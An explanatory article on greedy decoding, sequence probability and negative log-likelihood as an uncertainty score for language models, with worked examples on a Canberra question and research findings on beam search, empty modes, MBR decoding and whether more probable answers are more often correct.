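# Greedy decoding and sequence probability as a measure of uncertainty in language models

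## How does a language model produce an answer by greedy decoding?

A large language model is a neural network that computes the probability of each possible next piece of a given text. To produce an answer, a program chooses one piece, appends it to the text, and runs the network again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete. The simplest rule for choosing is greedy decoding, in which the program always takes the most probable piece.

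Multiplying the probabilities of all the pieces in an answer gives the probability that the model assigns to the whole answer. This takes almost no extra computation, because the network has already calculated the probability of each piece. Researchers often treat a high result as a sign that the answer is right and a low one as a sign that it may be wrong. How well this works depends a good deal on where the probabilities come from.

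### Tokens and their probabilities

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Most developers build this vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new symbol. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) demonstrates this on the string "abcababc". Replacing the most common pair, "ab", with "d" gives "dcddc", and then replacing "dc" with "e" gives "ede". The two merges shorten the string from eight symbols to three but add two symbols to the vocabulary.

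Tokenization turns most common English words into single tokens, but it splits words in other languages into smaller pieces. For example, Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) counts 27 tokens in a 12-word German title. The number of tokens matters because each token contributes one factor to the probability of the answer. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024) puts the vocabulary of modern models at well over a hundred thousand tokens.

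For a given text, the network outputs one number per token in the vocabulary, called a logit. Logits can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(v) = exp(zᵥ) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ)

Here zᵥ is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Exponentiating makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the values add up to one. Jurafsky and Martin give a toy example with four candidates to follow "So long and thanks for". The logits 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become the probabilities 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Adding the same constant to all four logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, because only the differences between logits matter.

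The network's computation ends with this list of probabilities. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, warns against the common phrase "predict the next best word" because the model supplies a distribution over the whole vocabulary, and picking one token from it is a separate decision. This decision is called decoding, and one model can give quite different answers under different decoding rules.

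### The greedy loop

Greedy decoding runs as follows.

1. Run the network on the prompt plus any answer tokens chosen so far.
2. Turn the logits into probabilities with softmax.
3. Take the token with the highest probability.
4. If it is the end token, stop. Otherwise append it to the text and return to step 1.

The end token is a special vocabulary entry that marks the end of a text. It has a logit like any other token, and the answer ends when that logit is the highest. Programs also set a maximum length in case the model never produces the end token. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, allowed at most 20 new tokens in most of their short-answer tests. If an answer is cut off by such a limit, the product of its token probabilities is the probability of an opening rather than of a complete answer.

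Step 2 is needed to calculate how probable the chosen token was. The token can be chosen without it, because the token with the largest logit always has the largest probability.

Each token the model chooses becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next one. Suppose the prompt asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*. "Charles" is a likely first token, and once it has been chosen, "Darwin" becomes a very likely second one. The model never revises a token, so an early choice constrains everything after it. This is why the method is called greedy, and why the finished answer is not always the most probable one the model could have given. Greedy decoding involves no randomness, so the same prompt produces the same answer as long as the network computes the same probabilities.

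Specialists disagree about how widely greedy decoding is used. Jurafsky and Martin write that people do not use it in practice with large language models, because its output is generic and often repetitive. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, call it widely used and point to Google's report on its Gemini models and to the standard programming interfaces. They probably have different uses in mind. A chat assistant benefits from some variety, whereas someone scoring a model on a set of questions mostly wants one definite answer to each.

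### The probability of a whole answer

The chain rule of probability connects single tokens to whole answers. It holds for any sequence of events: the probability that all of them happen is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. For a prompt x and an answer y made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, it reads

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

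This product is the sequence probability. The network computes every factor while generating the answer, so the formula is exact.

The last token, yₙ, is the end token, and its probability belongs in the product. Jurafsky and Martin explain why in a footnote on simpler models. Without an end token, the probabilities of all one-word texts add up to one, as do those of all two-word texts, and so on for every length. Each length would have its own distribution, and a short answer could not be compared with a long one. With the end token, the probabilities of all finished texts of every length together add up to one, as long as the model assigns no probability to texts that never end.

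In practice, programs add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves. Probabilities are at most one, so a long product can become too small for the computer to represent, which is called numerical underflow. For example, the smallest positive number in the usual double-precision format is about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, and the product for 1,100 tokens with a probability of one half each is smaller than that. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and for those 1,100 tokens the sum of the natural logarithms is about −762, which a computer can store easily.

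Logarithms of probabilities are negative or zero, so it is convenient to flip the sign. The result is the negative log-likelihood, or NLL:

NLL(y) = −log p(y | x) = −[log p(y₁ | x) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

The NLL uses the natural logarithm. An answer with probability 1 has an NLL of 0, and the NLL rises without limit as the probability approaches 0. Ranking answers by NLL therefore gives the reverse of ranking them by probability. In greedy decoding, the program keeps a running total of the NLL by adding the negative logarithm of the highest token probability at each pass through the loop. Aichberger and colleagues call the final total G-NLL and propose it as a measure of uncertainty.

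### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, the prompt is a question about the capital of Australia, which is Canberra. For simplicity, each chunk of words counts as one token.

The first token is "The" with probability 0.5, "Canberra" with 0.4 or "Sydney" with 0.1. If it is "The", the answer continues with "capital is Canberra" with probability 0.6 or "answer is Sydney" with 0.4. If it is "Canberra", the end token follows with probability 0.9 and ", Australia" with 0.1. After every other complete answer, the end token has probability 1.

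Greedy decoding first picks "The", which has probability 0.5, over options with probabilities 0.4 and 0.1. It then picks "capital is Canberra", which has probability 0.6, over an option with probability 0.4. The end token follows with probability 1. The answer is "The capital is Canberra", with a sequence probability of 0.5 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.30 and an NLL of 0.69 + 0.51 + 0 = 1.20.

The model can give five complete answers in all:

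| Complete answer | Token probabilities, end token last | Sequence probability | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital is Canberra | 0.5 × 0.6 × 1 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| The answer is Sydney | 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| Canberra | 0.4 × 0.9 | 0.36 | 1.02 |
| Canberra, Australia | 0.4 × 0.1 × 1 | 0.04 | 3.22 |
| Sydney | 0.1 × 1 | 0.10 | 2.30 |

The five probabilities add up to 1, as they must. The third and fourth rows show the effect of the end token. "Canberra" has probability 0.40 as a first token, which splits into 0.36 for the answer that stops there and 0.04 for the one that continues. Without the end token, the short answer would get the full 0.40, and the 0.04 would be counted twice.

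No one can write out such a table for a real model, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10⁵⁰ different sequences of ten tokens. The probability of any single answer is still easy to compute.

### Sampling, temperature and beam search

The main alternative to greedy decoding is sampling, which draws each token at random according to its probability. Aboulalaâ compares it to throwing a dart at a line of length one, divided into a piece for each token that is as long as the token's probability. Greedy decoding always takes the longest piece. In the example, sampling draws "The" as the first token half the time. Over many runs, each complete answer appears at a rate equal to its sequence probability, so "The answer is Sydney" appears in about one run out of five.

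Plain sampling is likely to pick an unsuitable token somewhere in a long text. Softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, and the thousands of unsuitable tokens together hold a noticeable share. Aboulalaâ calculates that if this share is 3% at each step, a text of 500 tokens is almost certain to contain at least one unsuitable token. The model then generates every later token from text that includes the mistake.

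The usual remedy is temperature, a number T by which the program divides all logits before applying softmax. This has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they sum to one. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, so the probabilities in the first step of the example, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, become 0.25, 0.16 and 0.01. Dividing by their sum, 0.42, gives about 0.595, 0.381 and 0.024. The leading token becomes more likely, and "Sydney" becomes much less likely. Temperatures above 1 bring the probabilities closer together. At T = 2 they are about 0.43, 0.38 and 0.19.

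As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. At T = 0.1, "The" has a probability of about 0.90, and at T = 0.01 the other two tokens have a combined probability of about two in ten billion. Sampling at T = 0.01 is therefore practically the same as greedy decoding, which is the exact limit at zero.

Temperature never changes the order of the tokens, so the greedy answer is the same at every setting, but its apparent probability changes. At T = 0.5, the path to "The capital is Canberra" has a probability of about 0.41 instead of 0.30. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, define sequence probability on the model's distribution before any temperature adjustment, which corresponds to T = 1. Anyone comparing scores from two systems should check that both follow this convention.

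Beam search is a third approach. At each step, it extends each of k partial answers with every possible next token and keeps the k most probable results. Like greedy decoding, it involves no chance, and with k = 1 the two methods are the same. Beam search has done well in machine translation, where the input largely determines the output.

### How to test an uncertainty score

An uncertainty score is a number assigned to an answer that should tend to be higher when the answer is wrong. The NLL is one candidate. To test a score, researchers run a model on many questions, label each answer right or wrong, and check how well the score separates the two groups. They mostly report the result with one of two measures.

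The first is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly picked wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly picked right one. Ties count as half (*PropUQ-MAS*, 2026). Suppose three right answers have NLLs of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.6, and two wrong ones have 0.9 and 2.3. The wrong answer has the higher NLL in five of the six possible pairs of one wrong and one right answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and scores that rank every wrong answer above every right one would give 1.

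The prediction-rejection ratio, or PRR, measures what the score is worth to someone who can withhold answers. Withhold the most uncertain answer first, then the next, and record the average quality of those that remain. The area under the resulting curve is then set against two others, one for withholding in random order and one for an oracle that always removes the worst answer first:

PRR = (area for the score − area for random order) / (area for the oracle − area for random order)

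The PRR is 0 for a score that performs at chance, 1 for one that matches the oracle, and negative for one that does worse than chance. If we withhold none, one, two, three and four of the same five answers by NLL, the accuracies of the remaining answers are 0.60, 0.75, 0.67, 1 and 1. The oracle's accuracies are 0.60, 0.75, 1, 1 and 1, and random order stays at 0.60 on average. Summed over the five points, the accuracies for NLL exceed those for random order by about 1.017, and the oracle's exceed them by 1.35, so the PRR is about 0.75.

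Unlike AUROC, PRR also works with graded quality, such as a mark for a translation. Published PRR values are not always comparable because papers use different portions of the curve. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) computes PRR over only the first half, on the grounds that withholding more than half of all answers is rarely practical. Other work uses the whole curve or cuts it off at 30%.

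### Why an answer needs a score

Greedy decoding returns one answer, which may be just as fluent when it is wrong ("The answer is Sydney") as when it is right ("The capital is Canberra"). Fadeeva and colleagues name medicine, education and law among the fields that are adopting language models, and readers in these fields may act on answers they cannot check. A usable uncertainty score would let a program hold back doubtful answers or pass them to a person. It could also save money in systems like those *ReDAct* (2026) studies, which use uncertainty to decide when a small model should defer to a large one.

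## Does greedy decoding find the most probable answer?

Greedy decoding often misses the most probable answer. In the Canberra example, it returned "The capital is Canberra", with a probability of 0.30, although "Canberra" alone had 0.36. "The" was the more probable first token, but two continuations then split its probability, while nearly all of the probability of "Canberra" stayed with the one-word answer. Greedy decoding compares tokens only by their probability at the current step, so it cannot account for how later tokens will divide that probability.

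The mode of a language model, for a given prompt, is the complete answer with the highest sequence probability. Greedy decoding always finds the mode if that answer has more than half of the total probability, because each of its tokens then has a probability above one half at its own step. Otherwise, greedy decoding is not guaranteed to find it. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) shows how to build a model whose mode has any chosen probability up to one half, but where the first token that greedy decoding picks rules out the mode.

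A greedy answer with an NLL below 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, must therefore be the mode. With a higher NLL, it may or may not be. Since no answer can be more probable than the mode, G-NLL is either equal to the mode's NLL or too high. In the example, it is 1.20 instead of 1.02.

### Searching for the mode

Comparing the probabilities of all possible answers would find the most probable one, but this is feasible only in the smallest cases, because the number of sequences of a given length is the vocabulary size raised to that length.

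In some simpler models, the next token depends only on the last few tokens, for example the last two. A search for the most probable answer can then discard all but the most probable of the partial texts that end in the same two tokens. A large language model computes the next token from the whole preceding text, so two partial texts with the same ending can continue quite differently, and the search can't safely discard the less probable one.

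Pachet and Roy (2026) prove in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* that finding the most probable sequence is NP-hard in general. Their proof uses SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. For a formula with m variables, they construct a model that first writes m tokens, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, which represent an assignment. If the assignment makes the formula true, the model then ends the text, and the sequence has probability 1/2ᵐ. If not, the model adds one of two equally likely filler tokens before ending, which halves the sequence's probability. With three variables, the two probabilities are 1/8 and 1/16.

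The mode of this model therefore contains a solution to the formula whenever there is one. A fast method for finding the mode of every such model could also be used to solve SAT quickly, and no one knows how to do that. Checking that a given sequence reaches some probability is much easier, because it only requires running the model on the sequence and multiplying its token probabilities.

*On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs* (Trauger and Tewari, 2025) proves that if a decoder can only ask the model for next-token probabilities, the number of steps it needs to be sure of finding the most probable sequence grows exponentially with the sequence's length in the worst case. That worst case is a model that gives every token the same probability at every step. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) shows that for recurrent networks, an older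 kind of language model, no algorithm can determine the most probable text in every case if the text's length has no limit.

These are worst-case results about models designed to be difficult. Trained models can be easier to search, and *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) describes a way to search them exactly. Adding a token to a partial answer can never raise its probability, so the program can discard a partial answer and all its continuations as soon as it is less probable than the best complete answer found so far.

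In the Canberra example, the search might start with the greedy answer, at 0.30, as the best so far. It discards "Sydney" immediately, because 0.1 is already below 0.30. It keeps "Canberra", at 0.4, and ending there gives a complete answer at 0.36, which becomes the new best. It also keeps "The", at 0.5, but the two continuations of "The" reach only 0.30 and 0.20. No other candidates remain, so "Canberra" is certainly the mode.

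This works well when the best answer is fairly probable, because the program can then discard most branches early. Otherwise, it can be very slow. When Stahlberg and Byrne looked for the best translation above a minimum length, they had to give up on sentences that took more than a day on one processor.

### How close greedy decoding and beam search come

Beam search reduces the risk of an early mistake by keeping several partial answers. With k = 2, it keeps both "The" and "Canberra" after the first step of the example. At the second step, the finished answer "Canberra" has the highest probability, 0.36, so beam search returns the mode. Baptista and colleagues describe a related method that chooses each token by looking for the best pair of tokens instead of the best single token. Neither method is guaranteed to find the mode, because a bad opening can look better than a good one for longer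 than the program looks ahead.

Stahlberg and Byrne used a neural network to translate 2,169 English sentences into German and measured how often decoding missed the most probable translation. Greedy decoding missed it for 73.6% of the sentences. Beam search missed it for 57.7% with k = 10 and for 53.6% with k = 100, which takes ten times as much computation. The small improvement from k = 10 to k = 100 suggests that widening the beam does little to fix most of the remaining errors. One main cause, according to Stahlberg and Byrne, is that beam search never compares partial answers of different lengths. A very short output may be less probable than the other candidates at the first step but more probable than any of them once they are complete.

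Aichberger and colleagues found that greedy decoding did much better in a synthetic study. They used a vocabulary of 20 tokens and sequences of four, so they could check all 160,000 possible sequences. They drew 2,000 artificial models at random. At each step, two of the 20 tokens held about 85% of the probability on average, a pattern they chose to resemble the output of real language models. Greedy decoding usually gave an accurate estimate of the NLL of the mode, and beam search did better still. In further tests with one random model for each combination of length and vocabulary size, up to 100 tokens, greedy decoding found the mode in every case but one, where beam search with a beam of two found it.

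These cases are too small and too regular to show how well greedy decoding works on real text. With only four tokens, greedy decoding has few chances to go wrong. All sequences also have the same length, which rules out competition between short and long answers, a main source of error in translation. The artificial models also have about the same amount of spread at every step. In real text, some openings lead to very predictable continuations and others to many different ones, and this difference caused greedy decoding's error in the Canberra example.

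Tests on real models can only approximate the most probable answer. *Reflection-Window Decoding* (2025) compares greedy decoding with beam search on MT-Bench, a set of questions for chat models, starting from different points in the response. Greedy decoding found less probable continuations than beam search at both early and late positions. Beam search can also miss the most probable continuation, so greedy decoding's true shortfall is at least as large as the measured one.

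For measuring uncertainty, the mode's probability matters more than its exact words. A greedy answer with probability 0.30 is a usable substitute for a mode with probability 0.36. Greedy answers become poor substitutes if this gap varies a lot from question to question, because the scores then rank the questions differently.

### Is the mode a good answer?

Stahlberg and Byrne's exact search found that the most probable translation was empty, containing only the end token, for 51.8% of the sentences. On BLEU, a 100-point scale for overlap with a human translation, the most probable translations scored 2.1, against 29.3 for greedy decoding and 30.3 for beam search. Greedy decoding and beam search produced decent translations only because they failed to find the most probable ones.

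For example, a translation of 20 tokens with a probability of 0.7 each has a sequence probability of about 0.0008. If the end token has a probability of 0.001 at the first step, the empty translation is more probable, even though the model would produce it only about once in a thousand random draws. Stahlberg and Byrne found that empty modes became more common as inputs got longer, and that for sentences of more than 40 tokens the mode was almost always empty. They concluded that the models did not properly account for whether a translation covers its source.

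Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, blamed searching for the mode, the most probable translation. They trained models to translate between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala, and drew 1,000 random translations of each test sentence. On sentences similar to the training data, the distinct translations sampled for each sentence together held 16% to 58% of the probability on average, depending on the language pair. On Nepali and Sinhala text from other sources, they held less than 1%. Eikema and Aziz call the mode "essentially arbitrary" because the probability is spread so widely. When the empty translation appeared in a sentence's samples, it made up about one in 1,000. The samples were also roughly the right length, while beam search tended to produce translations that were too short.

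Aboulalaâ makes the same point with a biased coin that lands heads with a probability of 0.9. In 100 tosses, the most probable sequence is 100 heads, because replacing any head with a tail makes the sequence nine times less probable. But the probability of 100 heads is only 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, and the expected number of heads is 90. Each sequence with exactly 90 heads is about 3.5 billion times less probable than 100 heads, but there are about 17 trillion such sequences, and together they have a probability of about 0.13.

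If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, greedy decoding would pick heads every time and so find the mode, the most probable sequence. But over many tosses, that sequence would be unlike nearly everything the coin produces. Long texts behave similarly. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of decoding methods, cites evidence that mode-seeking methods often produce outputs outside the range of typical texts for the model. The effect is much weaker in short sequences. Five heads in a row have a probability of 0.59, so the mode of five tosses is also what usually happens.

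Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, applied the exact search to large language models. They reduced its memory needs enough to run it on LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, and on Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA-7B trained further on instructions and replies. They used 1,000 prompts for each model. The table shows their results beside those for translation.

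| Model | Task | Share of inputs with an empty mode |
|---|---|---|
| Base-size translation model (Stahlberg and Byrne) | English to German | 51.8% |
| Larger translation model (Stahlberg and Byrne) | English to German | 25.8% |
| MarianMT (Yoshida and colleagues) | Chinese to English | 57.7% |
| LLaMA-7B (Yoshida and colleagues) | Following instructions | 70.7% |
| Alpaca (Yoshida and colleagues) | Following instructions | 16% |
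| Guanaco (Yoshida and colleagues) | Following instructions | 7.7% |

Size alone did not prevent empty modes. LLaMA-7B is more than 20 times as large as the MarianMT model but had them more often, although the tasks differ. Training on complete replies helped a great deal but did not remove every bad mode. For 46 prompts, Alpaca's mode was a placeholder for a missing output, and Guanaco's was often a piece of the prompt.

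Whether the mode was empty depended strongly on the kind of question. Most of the prompts for which LLaMA-7B had a non-empty mode asked for a single fact. Alpaca and Guanaco mostly had empty modes on open-ended requests, which have many good replies. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) also reports that the non-empty modes of the instruction-trained models were usually of high quality. So the mode seems a reasonable target for short factual questions, where researchers also most often test sequence probability as an uncertainty score. These are small models from 2023, and the percentages may be very different for current ones.

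Yoshida and colleagues also offer an explanation that partly reconciles the two earlier views. Even a model that has learned its training distribution perfectly can have a bad mode if the data contain a little repetitive noise. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, and a small share of the training examples contain one of 10 bad outputs instead. A good translation remains the mode as long as the bad share is below one third. If the task is instead to write the abstract of a scientific paper, with 2¹⁰⁰ equally good possibilities, each good abstract has so little probability that a bad output becomes the mode once the bad share exceeds about 8 in 10³⁰.

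An empty mode is therefore weak evidence that a model is bad overall, since good answers can rank just below it. Yoshida and colleagues searched a translation model for the most probable output of a fixed length, up to 12 tokens. The output was almost always fluent and relevant when the length left room for a full sentence.

### What the mode is best for

The best answer to return depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose the right answer is a random draw from the model's own distribution. Under zero-one loss, any answer that differs from it has a loss of 1, and an exact match has a loss of 0. Returning an answer h then has an expected loss of 1 − p(h | x), which is lowest for the mode, the most probable answer. The later argument for sequence probability as an uncertainty measure also uses this loss.

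The zero-one loss makes sense for multiple-choice questions but is very crude for free text, because it treats "Canberra, Australia" as just as wrong as "Sydney" when the expected answer is "Canberra". Trauger and Tewari study less strict losses that compare texts piece by piece. At one extreme, the loss counts the positions at which two texts have different tokens, and the best answer under it need not be the most probable one. They prove that for every loss in this family, no fast decoder is optimal for all models.

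Minimum Bayes risk decoding, or MBR, replaces exact matching with a measure of similarity. It picks the answer that is most similar, on average, to all the answers the model might give:

h* = argmaxₕ Σᵧ p(y | x) u(y, h)

Here u(y, h) is a utility, a number that measures how well h would serve if y were the right answer. If u is 1 when the two texts are identical and 0 otherwise, the sum is p(h | x), and MBR returns the mode.

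Suppose a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.30 and gives three wordings of the answer Canberra probabilities of 0.28, 0.25 and 0.17. The mode is "Sydney". If the utility is 1 for any two answers that name the same city and 0 otherwise, "Sydney" has an expected utility of 0.30 and each wording of Canberra has 0.70, so minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding returns Canberra.

No program can compute the sum over all possible answers, so Eikema and Aziz estimate it from samples. They draw 30 random translations, compare each one with all 30 using METEOR, an automatic measure of translation quality, and return the one with the highest average score. An empty translation gets a low average because it resembles none of the others. Averaged over the Nepali and Sinhala pairs, MBR scored 34.0 to beam search's 32.6 on text like the training data, and 26.0 to 24.3 on other text. Beam search remained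 ahead for German, where the models had far more training data, scoring 37.1 to MBR's 34.4 on the standard news test.

Greedy decoding's main advantage is that it needs little computation, and MBR lacks this advantage. With 30 samples, MBR requires generating 30 answers and making 900 comparisons for each question. The extra work is easiest to justify when many different texts would be acceptable. If a question has one short answer and the model puts most of its probability on a single wording, greedy decoding and MBR will usually return the same answer.

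## Does more probable text mean more correct answers?

A model's more probable answers are usually correct more often when compared across different questions, but among several answers to the same question, the more probable ones are usually no more likely to be correct than the others. Decoding methods that find more probable text also do not reliably give more correct answers. Zenn and Geiping found this pattern by measuring sequence probability and correctness for eight decoding methods on six benchmarks.

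The models, with up to 8 billion parameters, came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 family. Each came in a base version, which was only pretrained, and a post-trained version, which was trained further to follow instructions. The benchmarks were MATH500 (mathematics), GPQA (science), MMLU (exam questions), MedQA (medicine), HumanEval (programming) and IFEval (following explicit instructions, such as those on format).

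Four of the eight methods change how the program draws each token. Low-temperature sampling increases the chance of drawing tokens that are already probable, and the other three discard improbable ones. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens with a combined probability of at least p, and ε-sampling keeps every token with a probability above ε. Beam search and best-of-N look for the mode, which is the most probable answer. The comparison includes greedy decoding as beam search with a single beam. Best-of-N draws N complete answers and returns the most probable one. The last two methods approximate power sampling, which draws whole answers and favors probable ones.

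### Comparing different questions

Suppose a model answers ten questions once each. If four of its five most probable answers are right but only one of its five least probable is, probability predicts correctness across the dataset. To measure this, Zenn and Geiping sorted a model's answers to a benchmark by log-probability, split them into ten equal-sized groups, and correlated the groups' average log-probability with their accuracy.

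For the base version of Qwen3-8B, the correlation was almost perfect on MATH500, weaker but positive on four other benchmarks, and negative on IFEval. Post-trained models had positive correlations nearly everywhere. Base models varied more, and their correlations on IFEval were consistently negative. Changing the decoding method or using the log-probability per token instead of the total made little difference.

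Zenn and Geiping suggest two possible reasons for the negative result on IFEval. The base models' training data may have contained few instructions, or the models may be poor at distinguishing likely text that follows an instruction from likely text that breaks it. For example, if a prompt asks for a product description without commas, the most natural description will probably contain commas.

Averaging hides the scatter of single answers, so the correlation between ten group averages can be near 1 even when probability separates right answers from wrong ones poorly. If accuracy rose evenly from 50% in the least probable group to 59% in the most probable one, the correlation could be exactly 1, but the AUROC would be only about 0.53. A rank correlation computed on single answers showed the same pattern as the grouped correlation, with less extreme values.

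The correlation between probability and correctness was also stronger where the model was more accurate. Across all combinations of model, method and benchmark, the strength of this correlation had a correlation with accuracy of 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for post-trained models. Probability is therefore least informative on tasks where the model is often wrong, which is where a warning would be most useful.

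### Changing the method or its settings

Suppose a model answers 500 questions at a temperature of 0.7 and again at 0.25, and the average NLL falls from 40 to 30. Probability and correctness move together within this method if accuracy rises from 60% to 64%, and in opposite directions if it falls to 57%.

Zenn and Geiping varied one setting of each method, such as the temperature, the number of beams or the N in best-of-N. Moving the setting in one direction almost always made the answers more probable, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose. They found no method for which accuracy changed in the same direction across models and benchmarks.

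They also compared the methods with each other. For example, if low-temperature sampling gets 60% of the questions right with an average NLL of 30, and best-of-32 lowers the average NLL to 25, does best-of-32 also get more than 60% right?

Compared with the baseline of sampling at a temperature of 0.25, many methods gave answers that were both more probable and more accurate, most clearly on MATH500. Results on the other benchmarks were mixed. Power sampling reliably found more probable answers, but they were sometimes less accurate. Token-by-token methods often produced less probable answers that were more accurate. No method reliably beat the baseline on all benchmarks, even with its best setting. A higher average probability is therefore a poor reason to choose a decoding method, and developers need to measure accuracy on their own model and task.

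### Comparing answers to the same question

Zenn and Geiping drew 32 answers to each question at a temperature of 0.25 and computed the rank correlation between probability and correctness for each question separately. A positive correlation means that the right answers to a question tended to be more probable than the wrong ones. The correlations were spread evenly around zero, except on MATH500, where they were positive on average. They tended to be higher for questions that the model usually got right, though they overlapped a great deal with those for other questions.

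This finding matters for self-consistency, a voting method that samples several answers to a question and returns the most common final result. A variant weights each vote by the answer's probability. Suppose three of five sampled answers end in 12, with probabilities of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02, and two end in 15, with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.01. A majority vote returns 12, but the weighted vote returns 15, by 0.06 to 0.04, because of a single high-probability answer.

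Weighting votes by probability helps only if the more probable answers to a question are more often right. In tests with Qwen3 models on MATH500, GPQA and MMLU, plain majority voting mostly did better than probability-weighted voting when the answers came from low-temperature sampling. When they came from power sampling, neither method was consistently better. Voting on answers from power sampling instead of ordinary sampling mostly raised accuracy on MATH500 and mostly lowered it on GPQA and MMLU.

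Zenn and Geiping also trained base models on their own answers (self-distillation). Training on answers from power sampling often improved accuracy on MATH500 and had mixed effects elsewhere. A model can improve by learning from its most probable answers only if they are better than its usual ones.

### How question difficulty can explain these results

Question difficulty probably explains much of this pattern, because it affects both probability and correctness. On harder questions, a model tends to be less confident at each step and more often wrong. Harder questions also tend to need longer answers, and each extra token lowers the sequence probability.

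Suppose a model answers an easy question and a hard question ten times each. All ten answers to the easy question have an NLL of 5, and nine are right. All ten answers to the hard question have an NLL of 40, and two are right. Within each question, right and wrong answers have the same NLL, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Over all 20 answers, however, the AUROC is about 0.85, because most right answers belong to the easy question and most wrong ones to the hard question.

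If a lower temperature reduces the two NLLs to 4 and 32 but leaves accuracy at 55%, the average NLL falls from 22.5 to 18. In this example, probability predicts correctness across questions, but it doesn't help to choose among answers to one question, and raising the probability doesn't improve accuracy.

Zenn and Geiping did not test this explanation, but it fits their finding that the correlation across questions depended on the dataset and the model but hardly on the decoding method. If it is right, a high NLL is mainly a sign that a question is hard for the model. It is much weaker evidence that another answer from the same model would be better.

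In their experiment, Zenn and Geiping capped answers at 3,072 tokens and mostly used the post-trained Qwen3 models with "thinking" switched off, so the models did not write out long reasoning first. With thinking switched on, many answers reached the cap before finishing, and accuracy fell on three of the six benchmarks, so the results may not hold for reasoning models that have room to finish. The beam search software also divided log-probabilities by length, which may be why beam search often returned long answers that were less probable and less accurate than the baseline's. The paper gives the number of models as 12 in one place and 14 in another, and it lists 14.

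### Power sampling and low temperature

Power sampling raises the probability of each complete answer to a power α greater than 1 and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

p_α(y | x) = p(y | x)^α / Σ p(y′ | x)^α

The sum runs over all possible answers y′. Low-temperature sampling looks similar, because a temperature of 1/α raises each token's probability to the power α. But it rescales the probabilities at every step instead of once for the whole answer, so it generally gives a different distribution. The table shows both methods for the Canberra example, with α = 2 and T = 0.5.

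| Complete answer | Model's own probability | Low temperature | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital is Canberra | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| The answer is Sydney | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Canberra | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Canberra, Australia | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| Sydney | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Low temperature makes the greedy answer, "The capital is Canberra", the most likely because it raises the probability of "The" at the first step. Power sampling works on the probabilities of complete answers, so it favours the mode, "Canberra". As α grows, power sampling approaches always returning the mode, while low-temperature sampling approaches greedy decoding.

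The two methods in the experiment approximate power sampling in different ways. Scalable power sampling writes the answer in blocks of tokens. It generates continuations of several candidate blocks to estimate how probable the rest of the answer would be after each one. Power-SMC writes many partial answers at once and from time to time replaces improbable ones with copies of probable ones. Both need much more computation than greedy decoding.

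Zenn and Geiping also give a formula that shows when power sampling can help. As α rises, the average of any property of the answers changes at a rate equal to the covariance of that property with the log-probability. If the property is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its average is the model's accuracy on the question. Raising α then improves accuracy only if the right answers have a higher average log-probability than the wrong ones. This fits power sampling's good results on MATH500, the only benchmark where the correlation within questions was positive on average.

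### Where greedy decoding does better than sampling

Greedy decoding is more accurate than sampling when the answer is a single choice and the model's probabilities match each option's chance of being right. Suppose such a model gives three options probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Greedy decoding always takes the first option and is right 60% of the time. Sampling is right only 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²), because it often picks a less probable option.

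*Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) gives a theorem on when greedy decoding is optimal and reports test results consistent with it. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for images and text, greedy decoding scored 73.2% on MMLU, while two sampling methods scored between 68.8% and 71.8%, depending on the temperature. On POPE, a test of whether a model reports objects that are not in a picture, greedy decoding beat top-p sampling for all four models tested.

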